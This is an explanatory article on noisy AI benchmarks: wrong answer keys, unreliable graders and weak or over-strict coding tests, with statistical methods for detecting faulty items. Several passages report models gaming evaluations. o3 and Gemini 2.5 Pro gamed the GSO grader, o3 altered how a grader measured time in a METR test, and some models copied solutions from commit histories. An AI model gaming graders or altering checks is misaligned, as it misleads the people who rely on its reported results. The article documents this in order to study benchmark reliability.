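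A later study, Paquin and Jain's *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), compared broader groups of subjects. It matched the MMLU-Redux verdicts to 5,984 questions and found faults in 4.7% of those in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and 7.0% of those in other subjects. Paquin and Jain expected STEM questions to need more multi-step reasoning, so the group expected to be harder to reason through had the lower fault rate. This may be because numbers are easier to check than claims about law or public opinion.

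Much of this difference comes from a single badly copied quiz in virology, which MMLU's designers didn't class as STEM. If all 57 of virology's faulty questions are in the count, leaving the subject out lowers the rate outside STEM to about 5.7% and removes more than half of the gap.

Paquin and Jain also estimated how hard each question was for 1,000 open-weight models, using *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers from which items each test-taker got right. An item's difficulty is the ability at which a model has an even chance of getting the point. The models' abilities average close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 1. Faulty questions had an average difficulty of 1.86, compared with −0.10 for the others. These estimates come from answers graded with the original keys, so the gap is weaker evidence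 than it appears that hard questions get bad keys.

The researchers had a measure that avoids this problem. They scored each question on nine features of its wording, such as how many reasoning steps it requires and how rare its words are. Together, the nine features explained less than 4% of the variation in difficulty. A language model that read the whole question and its answer options predicted about 13%. Text features therefore predict difficulty too poorly to settle whether harder questions have worse answer keys. Ratings by specialists, like FrontierMath's tiers, are more promising.

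Measured noise in MMLU is a lower bound too, at least for wrong keys. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder found 29 wrong keys that MMLU-Redux had not already dealt with. One of the wrong keys in their study again belongs to an easy question, about what happens to net exports and GDP when Americans import an entertainment system made in China. The keyed answer is that both fall. Net exports do fall, but GDP doesn't change, as students learn in a first economics course.

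### Graders and olympiad problems

Difficulty has a clearer effect on graders. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) cleaned Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 math competition problems. A mathematician read every problem twice. The team edited 647 problems and marked 247 as unsuitable for automatic grading, mostly because they asked for a proof or an estimate or depended on an image. The remaining 4,181 make up the main part of the new version, Omni-MATH-2.

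Five leading models answered these problems, and two language models graded the answers against the key: Omni-Judge, which the benchmark's original builders had trained for the purpose, and GPT-5 mini. The team split the problems into four equal groups by the dataset's difficulty ratings. For three of the five models, Omni-Judge gave lower scores than GPT-5 mini in every group, and the gap widened from about 3 points on the easiest problems to between 7 and 12 on the hardest. For the other two models, Omni-Judge's scores were about 2 points lower than GPT-5 mini's on the easiest problems and 2 to 4 points higher on the hardest.

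A difference between two scores understates how often graders disagree, because opposite mistakes cancel out. For GPT-5, the two graders' overall scores were nearly the same, yet they disagreed on 338 of its answers, or 8%. Two mathematicians checked 100 of these disagreements. In the cases where the problem and its answer key were sound, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, usually because it misjudged whether two expressions were equal.

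Some of these mistakes were on simple fractions, but hard problems tend to have answers that are harder to compare. A problem from a Chinese team selection test asks for the smallest possible value of a certain sum over the orderings of the numbers 1 to n. The key gives the answer as another sum,

min(n, 1) + min(n − 1, 3) + min(n − 2, 5) + … + min(1, 2n − 1),

while GPT-5 answered n(n + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number. The two are equal for every n, but it takes a proof to see it. GPT-5 mini accepted the answer and Omni-Judge rejected it. The key was right and so was the model, and the item was faulty only because its grader wasn't good enough at mathematics.

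This is some of the best evidence that harder items are noisier, but it has limits. The mathematicians checked a sample of disagreements over one model's answers, not a random sample at each level of difficulty. Checking disagreements also misses cases where both graders make the same mistake. A better grader removes much of the problem, so the result is more about Omni-Judge than about hard mathematics in general.

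The study provides much less information about the keys themselves. Among the 100 disagreements, the mathematicians happened to find 11 wrong or incomplete keys and three badly posed problems. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists only (2, 1), (3, 1) and their reversals. It omits infinitely many others, including (9, 2), which works because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a correct general description of the pairs, but GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because it had been told to treat the key as correct.

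Ballon and colleagues did not check all the keys, partly because some items, including some in the hardest group, had no reliable answer to check against. An audit that leaves out the hardest items because nobody can verify them will make the keys for hard items look more accurate than they are.

Other faults in Omni-MATH were unrelated to difficulty. One of the easiest problems asks for the perimeter of "the figure shown" but has no figure. GPT-5 responded with a request for the figure, and Omni-Judge marked this wrong because the answer key gave 23. For 28 of the 61 problems that originally had an image, GPT-5 replied that it lacked the information to solve them, and the graders counted nearly all of these replies as failures.

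### Specialists who disagree

On the hardest questions, a checker's own answer may be less reliable than the answer key. For example, specialists wrote the multiple-choice questions in GPQA, which cover biology, physics and chemistry, and other specialists in the same field then answered them. On the full set, the second group chose the writer's answer 65% of the time.

Specialists disagreed with the keyed answer on 35% of the questions, but not all of those questions are faulty. The builders read the specialists' comments and found that in a quarter of the disagreements the specialist had admitted or described a mistake of their own. Counting these as agreement raises the agreement rate from 65% to about 74%. The other 26% still includes sound questions on which a specialist made a mistake without realising it. A specialist can also choose the keyed answer for a bad reason, so agreement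 doesn't guarantee that a question is sound.

FrontierMath had reviewers read someone else's solution, which undercounts faults because reviewers tend to overlook mistakes. GPQA had specialists answer each question from scratch. They sometimes get a sound question wrong, so counting their disagreements with the answer key overstates the number of faults. Both errors grow with difficulty. A rising rate of disagreement among experts is therefore weak evidence that the answer keys are getting worse, unless the experts go on to settle who was right, as they did for HLE's 15.4%.

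The builders used the 74% as an estimate of the highest score worth measuring on the full set. Up to that point, a higher score probably means a model is better at science. A model that scores above 74% must be getting credit on questions where specialists disagree, perhaps because it is good at predicting the answer the question writer had in mind. The limit is approximate, because a model that knew the answer to every sound question and guessed among four options on the other 26% would score about 80%.

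A reader can also work out the intended answer to some flawed questions. A physicist pointed out an error in a formula in one GPQA question about quantum operations, but could still tell which option the writer intended because only one met the general requirements for such an operation. Most people who use GPQA use a smaller subset called Diamond, which contains only questions that both specialists answered correctly, or that one answered correctly while the other made a demonstrable mistake. The accuracy ceiling on Diamond should therefore be much closer to 100%.

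Checks like these are expensive. GPQA cost about $120,000, with specialists earning almost $100 an hour on average. A budget of that size buys far fewer independent answers when each question takes a specialist days, as in FrontierMath. Harder questions can therefore also end up with worse answer keys because the builders can't afford to check them as thoroughly, and more money would reduce these errors.

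### Research judgments with two options

For some tasks, nobody can derive or look up the answer, so the answer key is an expert's opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

If people agree with the labels only 77% of the time, some of the labels are presumably wrong, or there is no right answer. Let e be the share of wrong labels and a the model's accuracy by the correct standard. If the errors are independent of what the model gets wrong, then

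score = 50% + (a − 50%) × (1 − 2e).

Label noise moves the score towards 50%. With 20% wrong labels, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 74%, and one that is right 60% of the time scores 56%. A model that guesses scores 50% at any noise level.

The human figure gives a rough estimate of e. Suppose each label comes from one expert, the humans it is compared with are equally good experts, and they all make mistakes independently. If each expert is wrong on about 13% of pairs, two of them will agree 77% of the time. A perfect judge would then score 87%, and the model's 60% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 64%. Even if the humans were always right and every disagreement were a labelling mistake, the model's true accuracy would be only about 69%. Label noise can therefore explain some of the model's low score, but not most of it.

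Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). Two models scored near 50% and one scored below it. Independent label noise pulls a model's true rate toward 50%, but can't push it below 50% if the model is any good at the task. The low score is therefore due either to luck or to systematic disagreement between the model and the experts.

Luck is quite possible with so few pairs. The standard error of a score near 50% on 92 pairs is about 5 percentage points, so a model that guesses will often score as low as 45% or as high as 55%. If three models guess, the chance that at least one scores 45% or less is over 40%. The earlier 60% is only about two standard errors above chance, so the apparent decline from one generation of models to the next may be mostly sampling noise.

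Systematic disagreement would mean that the model consistently chooses proposals for a quality that the experts mark down. For example, it might tend to choose ambitious proposals while the experts prefer feasible ones. We can't tell from the score alone who is right, because experts can share a bias just as models can. Testing the model on new pairs would help distinguish systematic disagreement from luck. Its score should move back to about 50% if it was guessing, but stay below 50% if it systematically disagrees with the experts.

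## When do faulty items make models look better than they are?

Faulty items make a model look better when they give it points for wrong answers, or for answers it can produce only because they were in its training data. Coding benchmarks provide the best evidence of both, because their answer keys are test suites, which can be too weak as well as too strict. Faulty items can also make a model look better without giving it undeserved points, if people assume that its remaining mistakes are all noise.

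### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a bug report or feature request that the project's developers have since resolved. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a patch, or change to the code. The benchmark then runs two kinds of tests that the model can't see. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others pass on the old code and should still pass with the patch. These check whether the patch has broken anything else.

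The developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so the tests can fail a patch that solves the problem differently. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench for this and other faults. Three of them reviewed each task, and one serious objection was enough to remove it. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. All 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified passed this screen.

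Many tasks in SWE-bench Verified were still faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers judged 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) to be extremely difficult or impossible to solve because of the tests or the description.

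In 49 of the 138 tasks, a patch can pass the tests only if it matches details of the developers' own code. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. The task description doesn't include that name, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check any of its behavior.

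In another 26 tasks, the tests check for something the description leaves out. For example, the developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three problems with one function in a single update. The task description mentions only one of them, that the function misses a solution to certain equations. The tests cover all three, so models often fix the described bug and still fail the task. The remaining seven faulty tasks had other problems.

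The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. The full share is at least that high, because OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. The audit therefore can't show whether faults are rarer among solved tasks. It was also unlikely to find tests that accept wrong patches, since tasks with such tests usually count as solved.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark after this audit. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) calls this the most visible instance of a problem researchers had been reporting for years. Ganhotra wants leaderboards to publish the hidden requirements their tests assume, so that readers can see when a model failed because it didn't guess one.

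### Passing a nearly impossible task

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had been trained on information about the change, since Django's code and release notes are public.

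These 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on the benchmark. If they are all among the 82 faulty ones, and a model with no prior exposure would pass one faulty task in ten, that model would pass about eight of the 82, far fewer than 31. But some of the tasks may have been easier than the reviewers thought. GPT-5.2 is also a stronger model than o3, and may have inferred some of the missing requirements from the surrounding code.

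How much a single success reveals depends on how easily a model could guess the missing detail. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the model has seen the solution by

P(pass, if it has seen the solution) / P(pass, if it has not).

A programmer might well choose the name `get_annotation` without having seen it, so passing a task that requires this name is only weak evidence of exposure. If a model would pass half the time after exposure and a fifth of the time without it, a pass raises the odds of exposure by a factor of only 2.5. A pass is stronger evidence when the required text is harder to guess. One task, removed from the original SWE-bench in 2024, has tests that require a warning to match wording that developers settled on in a discussion the model can't see. If the model would produce that wording one time in a thousand without exposure, and would still pass half the time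 after it, a pass raises the odds by a factor of 500.

Success on a faulty item can therefore be a warning sign, much like an ImageNet classifier's "correct" prediction of an object that isn't in the picture. A high enough overall score can be one too. A model that failed all 82 faulty tasks could score at most 83.6%, so any higher score would have to include successes on some of them. The best reported score at the time of the audit was below that limit, at 80.9%.

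Exposure also hides faulty items from auditors. If o3 had memorised the fix for a task with an over-strict test, it would have solved that task consistently, and OpenAI would not have included it among the 138 tasks it audited.

### SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, partly because models showed fewer signs of having seen its solutions. By July, the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That month, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and withdrew its recommendation.

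An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code several times for each task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers examined each flagged task and formed their own view before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

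Most of the broken tasks have tests that are too strict or descriptions that are vague or misleading, and these faults tend to lower models' scores. Others have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The two reviews differed most on these weak tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

Both figures for weak tests are probably too low. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a task with weak tests produces few failures. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

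Models get points on many broken tasks. The top-scoring model, at 80.3%, fails about 144 of the 731 tasks. Even if all 144 were broken, it would still have passed 56 of the 200 tasks that the agents judged broken, or 105 of the engineers' 249. Weak tests can't account for all of these passes, because they were the main fault in only about 30 tasks by the agents' count and 69 by the engineers'. The model must therefore have passed at least about 26 tasks with a different main fault by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers'.

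Some of those tasks may have been solvable if the model guessed what the tests required, and solutions to others may have leaked. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past code changes.

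### Wrong patches that pass

Researchers have measured how often weak tests accept wrong code by running more thorough tests on patches that had passed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) did this for three coding tools on SWE-bench Verified.

One of the accepted patches was for SymPy, which is supposed to reject points with imaginary coordinates. When users switched off automatic evaluation, it rejected ordinary points as well. The tool's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. Ordinary points worked again and the benchmark's tests passed, but SymPy now accepted imaginary coordinates too.

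The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. When Wang and colleagues ran the rest of each project's tests too, an average of 7.8% of the accepted patches failed.

| Tool | Reported score | Score with all the developers' tests | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 62.2% | 57.0% | 5.2 |
| LearnByInteract | 60.2% | 55.6% | 4.6 |
| OpenHands | 53.0% | 49.2% | 3.8 |

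The strongest tool lost the most points here. These weak tests still reject most bad patches, and a wrong patch has to be close to a real fix to pass them. Better tools presumably write such patches more often.

The team then had a language model write tests to expose differences in behavior between a tool's patch and the developers' fix. It found differences for 29.6% of the accepted patches. A patch that behaves differently can still be correct, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and four correct, and could not decide on the other 51. From this, Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of all accepted patches are wrong, which inflates scores by about six points. If the undecided patches were wrong too, the share would be more than a quarter.

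A later study of newer agents, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), found a higher figure. GPT-5 wrote extra tests for the parts of the code that each fix affects. It also wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then added tests to catch them. Of 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the stronger tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. Agents lost 14.6 points on average.

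In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 contained faulty logic and 35 fixed only part of the problem. Many agents had apparently done only enough to address the visible complaint.

Stronger tests can also be unfair. The researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that the tests for 53 tasks required details specific to the developers' fix, the same fault OpenAI had found in the original tests. They corrected those tests before calculating the figures above. Without these corrections, the stronger tests reject 15% of the patches and lower the average score by 11.2 points.

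Even the corrected tests can be disputed. One task asks for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program. The developers' fix converts the password to text first, but 25 accepted patches don't, so they fail if the password is stored as a number. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong. Yet the request, as they summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so the new test arguably checks an unstated requirement. The 7.8% from the developers' own tests is the safest estimate of wrong patches, though a low one. The 19.8% depends more on judgment about what a fix should cover.

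### Opposite corrections to one benchmark

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified implies that scores are too low, while the stronger tests from Yu and colleagues imply that they are too high. The findings differ because the two teams examined different results. OpenAI looked at tasks that a model often failed, where most grading errors are rejections of correct solutions. Yu and colleagues looked only at patches that had passed, so their corrections could only lower a score.

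The two corrections are also similar in size. Of the 106 tasks that the top agent failed before the stronger tests, OpenAI had faulted at most 82. Repairing those could raise the agent's score by as much as 16.4 points, if it solved every one, and the stronger tests lowered it by 16.6. Neither team applied both corrections to the same model, so even the direction of the net bias is uncertain. An audit meant to measure that bias has to include solved items as well as failed ones.

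The 2024 screen may have left SWE-bench Verified with weaker tests. Its reviewers rated how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution, but could report weak tests only in a free-form comment. A test suite that checks very little rejects few valid solutions, so it passes such a screen easily.

This complicates OpenAI's original evidence that the screen had worked. With the best open-source setup, GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the screened one, and average scores rose even among tasks of similar estimated difficulty. OpenAI attributed the rise to removing impossible tasks. That is probably the main reason, given how many tasks the reviewers flagged, but a larger share of weak test suites would also have raised the scores.

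Weak tests seem to occur in hard benchmarks too. Yu and colleagues repeated their experiment on 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where the best agent at the time scored only 45.9%. Agents lost an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers conclude that a benchmark's difficulty is unrelated to the strength of its tests. Two benchmarks are too few to establish that, and the 150 tasks were all ones that at least one agent had passed. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a hard benchmark has strict tests.

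### Weak tests in a carefully checked benchmark

The best way to find weak tests is to read them, whether or not models pass. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, the blogger jonathanpgabor tried this on Terminal-Bench 2, which gives AI agents command-line tasks. The benchmark's builders had given each task an average of three hours of human review and had also used an agent to look for ways to cheat.

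Claude Opus 4.5 read the instructions, files, reference solution and tests for every task, and rated the tests' coverage from 1 to 5. It gave 15 tasks a 3 or lower. The blogger checked these by hand, found real faults in ten, dismissed two as false alarms and could not judge the other three.

In one of the ten, someone has lost changes to a website, and the agent has to recover them with the version-control program Git and merge them into the main copy. The tests check only the contents of the final files. The agent can read a folder that contains finished versions of those files, so it could pass by copying them without recovering or merging anything. In another task, the agent has to write a pattern that finds internet addresses in a log. The reference solution wrongly accepts some addresses with a leading zero, and no test covers them, so an agent can make the same mistake and pass.

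A gap in the tests raises a model's score only if the model submits faulty work that the gap lets through, and the blogger describes the file-copying trick as a theoretical possibility. But models have exploited such gaps on other benchmarks. The same post reports that more than half of o3's "solutions" on GSO, a benchmark about making programs run faster, gamed the grader, as did all of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In a separate test by the evaluation group METR, o3 was asked to speed up a piece of code and instead changed how the grader measured time. When models look for gaps in a grader, false acceptance could increase as they become more capable.

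### Real mistakes dismissed as noise

People who assume that a model's last few failures on an old benchmark are only noise can also miss real mistakes, as Vendrow and colleagues found when they cleaned fifteen such benchmarks.

They gave each question to several leading models, and a person inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, and corrected the answer key where only the key was wrong. For VQA v2.0, they relabelled every question by hand.

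The table shows the share of questions removed or corrected, and the average number of failures for 24 models from January 2025. The best of these models was OpenAI's o1 at its high setting, and the last column shows how many of the cleaned questions it still got wrong.

| Benchmark | Questions sampled | Faulty | Average failures, original | Average failures, cleaned | o1's failures, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
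| SingleOp (arithmetic) | 159 | 5.7% | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| SingleEq (arithmetic) | 109 | 8.3% | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 174 | 3.4% | 3.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 300 | 10.0% | 18.8 | 4.3 | 0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 300 | 9.0% | 10.1 | 5.2 | 2 |
| MMLU high school mathematics | 270 | 0.7% | 20.5 | 19.5 | 1 |
| Logical deduction | 200 | 0% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Object counting | 200 | 4.5% | 6.3 | 4.8 | 0 |
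| Navigate (following directions) | 200 | 0% | 5.9 | 5.9 | 0 |
| TabFact (reading tables) | 200 | 15.0% | 17.3 | 4.3 | 0 |
| HotpotQA (reading) | 250 | 28.8% | 26.4 | 2.3 | 0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 250 | 36.0% | 56.2 | 9.9 | 5 |
| DROP (reading) | 250 | 18.8% | 28.4 | 6.6 | 0 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 2.5% | 16.6 | 15.0 | 5 |
| VQA v2.0 (photographs) | 600 | 58.7% | not measured | not measured | 10 |

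The assumption that noise explains models' failures was nearly right for some benchmarks, such as HotpotQA, where faulty questions caused 91% of the failures. It was badly wrong for others, such as MMLU's high school mathematics, where they caused 5%, and Winograd, where they caused 10%. Anyone who attributed the failures on those last two benchmarks to noise was overlooking a real failure rate of more than 7%.

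GSM8K shows that a noise rate alone isn't enough to determine whether faulty items make models look better than they are. Vendrow and colleagues mention a 5% error rate in their introduction, but their counts come to 27 faulty questions in 300, or 9%. The average model failed about 3% of the original questions. Faulty questions explained only about half of those failures, even though there were enough of them to explain them all.

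This happens because models were marked correct on most of the faulty questions. Cleaning removed about five failures per model, so the average model must have been marked correct on about 22 of the 27 faulty questions. One of these questions describes cows in "ten stalls", then refers to "twenty stalls" in the next sentence. A model that ignores the contradiction can still work out an answer using twenty stalls, as the question's writer presumably did.

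Cleaning GSM8K raised the average model score from 96.6% to 98.1%, so the faulty questions had been lowering scores, not inflating them. They made models look better only because people could attribute the models' real mistakes to faulty questions.

Some of those mistakes were systematic. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked how many six-seat buses a school needs for 4,422 students. It correctly divided to get 737, then reasoned that there can't be a fraction of a bus and rounded up to 738. On similar problems, it made this error about 20% of the time when the right answer was a prime number. Other models were reliable in one area and weak in another. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high setting, missed at most two questions on each of the six mathematics benchmarks but missed 35 of the 164 cleaned questions from SQuAD 2.0.

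The cleaned benchmarks still contain some faults. Nobody inspected a question if every model agreed with its answer key, and Truong and colleagues later found more invalid questions in GSM8K and in MMLU's high school mathematics. In one recurring fault, a GSM8K question calls for compound growth but its answer key uses simple addition. If every model makes the same mistake as the question's writer, they are all marked correct, and an audit of failures will miss the question.

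Human checkers also make mistakes. The cleaned MMLU questions share 100 items with MMLU-Redux, and the two sets of verdicts differ on one of them. Vendrow and colleagues concluded that an MMLU-Redux expert had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

The 24 models are nearly two years old, so their failures don't show how reliable today's models are. The samples are also small, so a model that answered all 274 cleaned GSM8K questions correctly could still have a true failure rate of about 1% on such simple problems.

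## Can patterns of model answers tell a wrong key from a hard question?

Patterns in the answers of many models can expose a wrong key before anyone has solved the question. The key may be wrong if weak models match it more often than strong ones, or if most models give the same answer and it differs from the key. These signs work well on subjects that strong models have mastered but become less reliable as questions get harder.

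Reading every question that a model missed, as Vendrow and colleagues did, is practical only when models miss few. On a harder benchmark with thousands of items, auditors have to choose which ones to read first.

### Item response theory

Item response theory, which Paquin and Jain used to estimate the difficulty of MMLU questions, was first a tool for analysing exams that people take. Its two-parameter version gives the chance that a model passes an item as

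P = 1 / (1 + exp(−d(t − b))),

where t is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty (the ability that gives a 50% chance) and d is its *discrimination*, which is how steeply the chance rises with ability. On an item with b = 1 and d = 2, models with abilities of −1, 0, 1 and 2 have chances of about 2%, 12%, 50% and 88%. If d is 0, all four have a 50% chance. If d is −2, the order reverses: the weakest has a 98% chance and the strongest 12%.

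A computer estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty and discrimination by searching for the values that make the observed table of passes and failures most probable.

A hard but sound item has a high b and a positive d, because mainly strong models pass it. A wrong key often makes d flat or negative. Strong models work out the true answer and lose the point, while weak models guess and sometimes hit the key. In this invented example, five models try three items:

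| Model | Score on the rest of the benchmark | Hard, sound item | Item with a wrong key | Item nobody passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 70% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 80% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Observed difficulty | | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Correlation with score | | 0.87 | −0.87 | undefined |

The hard item and the wrongly keyed one have the same observed difficulty, but their correlations with the models' other scores have opposite signs. Five models are too few to make this difference reliable, because if two of the five pass an item at random, they will be the two weakest one time in ten.

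The item that all five models fail gives no information about its discrimination d, not even whether d is positive or negative. Suppose the models' abilities run from −2 to 2. If d = 1 and b = 20, each model has less than a one in ten million chance of passing, so five failures are almost certain. Five failures are also almost certain if d = 3 and b = 20, or if d = −1 and b = −20.

Answer patterns can't separate wrong keys from hard questions when every model fails. This is a serious gap, because those items are often the most suspect. On ImageNet, 61% of the images that all 66 classifiers missed had a wrong label. Screening for questions that several models fail keeps mostly items that all of those models missed, so their results can't show which of the remaining items are faulty. Answer patterns can help only after other models pass some of these items.

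### "Fantastic Bugs" and the assumption of one ability

Truong and colleagues start from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score. This score contains everything the benchmark can reveal about a model if only the number of items passed matters, not which ones. They prove that if this is true, and a model's results on different items are independent once its ability is fixed, every item must follow the curve above with the same positive d. Models that pass one item should then be more likely to pass any other and to have a high total score, so an item that breaks this pattern is suspect.

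They measure violations with three statistics:

- The tetrachoric correlation compares two items. It treats each pass or failure as the visible result of a continuous ability and estimates how strongly the two abilities are correlated. An item's value is the average over all its pairings.
- The scalability coefficient adds up how much an item varies together with all the others and compares the sum with what chance would produce.
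- The item–total correlation compares success on the item with the model's total score, much like the last row of the table above.

The sign of a tetrachoric correlation is easy to check by hand because it matches the sign of ad − bc, where a is the number of models that pass both items, d is the number that fail both, and b and c are the numbers that pass only the first and only the second. For the hard item and the wrongly keyed one in the table, no model passes both, one fails both, two pass only the hard item, and two pass only the wrongly keyed one. The result is 0 × 1 − 2 × 2 = −4, so the correlation is negative.

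The team applied the method to nine benchmarks, using published results from between 40 and 91 models on each. The benchmarks covered school mathematics, medicine, Thai exams and safety, among other subjects. Reviewers, including two licensed medical professionals and a native Thai speaker, read the 50 items on each benchmark with the most suspicious tetrachoric correlations. They confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 items (84%) on one benchmark, the highest share among the nine.

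Success on a faulty item can be unrelated to ability, or even negatively related to it. The answer to a GSM8K question about the price of popsicles and ice cream is $7, but the grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", so passing depended on how a model writes prices. The safety benchmark AIR-Bench contains a request, in heavy slang, for a scheming character who is a "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur". "Bird" here means a woman, and the item tests whether a model will write a negative stereotype. Models that misunderstood the slang and wrote about actual birds scored better than models that understood it.

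The earlier audit of GSM8K by Vendrow and colleagues had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, so even 50 correct flags would have found only 57% of them. The three statistics did better on this test than two simpler measures of disagreement, but each missed faults that the others found, and the rate at which they found faults fell quickly after the first flags. An expert using the method also found 16 invalid questions that the earlier audit had missed, so some of the apparent false alarms were real faults.

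The assumption that a test measures a single ability is never quite true. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, was nearly perfect on school mathematics and much weaker on a reading benchmark. On a test that mixes the two, a sound reading question might correlate weakly with the total score. Truong and colleagues show that correlations stay positive when the different skills are positively correlated and more of any skill never lowers the chance of answering an item correctly. Otherwise, a sound item can have a negative correlation and look faulty.

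The method also needs a varied group of models. An exam may have thousands of test-takers, while a benchmark often has results from fewer than 100 models, many with similar training data. The method's precision on GSM8K rose as the researchers included more models, from more developers, and larger or newer systems. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

### The 114-model audit

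*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, by Sander Land and Daniel Bikel of the AI company Writer, used 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Three are multiple-choice tests of science and mathematics. In the other four, which developers use to test AI judges, the task is to pick the best of two or four responses to a request.

The two-parameter curve describes a wrong key poorly. A negative d implies that very weak models pass nearly every time, whereas in reality they only hit the wrong key by luck. Land and Bikel therefore use a curve with a floor L and a ceiling U:

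P = L + (U − L) / (1 + exp(−d(t − b))).

The floor is roughly the chance of matching the key by guessing, and the ceiling, U, is the chance that an extremely strong model matches it. The method fits each item twice, once with U fixed at 1 and once with U fixed at 0, and compares how well the two curves explain the models' results. With U = 1, the chance of matching the key rises with ability towards 100%, as it should on any sound item, even a hard one. With U = 0 and a floor of 25%, that chance falls from 25% for weak models to zero for strong ones. The method flags the item if the falling curve fits better.

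Estimating models' ability this way is circular because the estimates depend on the same keys that are under suspicion. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the known faults were removed and second from the top afterwards. Anyone relying on the original ranking would have treated its disagreements with wrong keys as a weak model's mistakes. Land and Bikel first estimated ability from the 16,300 items on which models with better results on other items were clearly more likely to succeed, then held those estimates fixed while they examined every item. Without this step, precision among the top 200 flagged items fell from 95% to 92%.

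The method flagged 874 items. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% had a wrong key, leaving aside items with no single best answer. If those items also count as faulty, 81% of the flagged items were faulty, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. That 3% is roughly 550 of about 18,300 unflagged items, so the method flagged a little over half of all faulty items.

These figures compare the flags with GPT-5.4's judgments, not people's. GPT-5.4 weighed the opinions of several strong models, and the flags also depend on strong models' answers, so a mistake those models share would count as a success for the method. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models left the ranking of suspicious items almost unchanged, but the remaining models could still share mistakes. GPT-5.4 did not judge the expert-level GPQA Diamond questions, because the researchers found them too hard to settle. They counted all of those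 keys as correct, so the 95% doesn't show how well the method works on very hard questions.

A much simpler method did nearly as well. Ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models gave a different answer from the key had 91.5% precision in the top 200. Counting all models equally had 73.5%, so most of the signal comes from the strongest models. The curves had little advantage when fewer models were available. With 15 models, the curves and the simple count were both right on about 85% of their top 100 flags, and with seven models the simple count was slightly better.

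#### Three sources of faults

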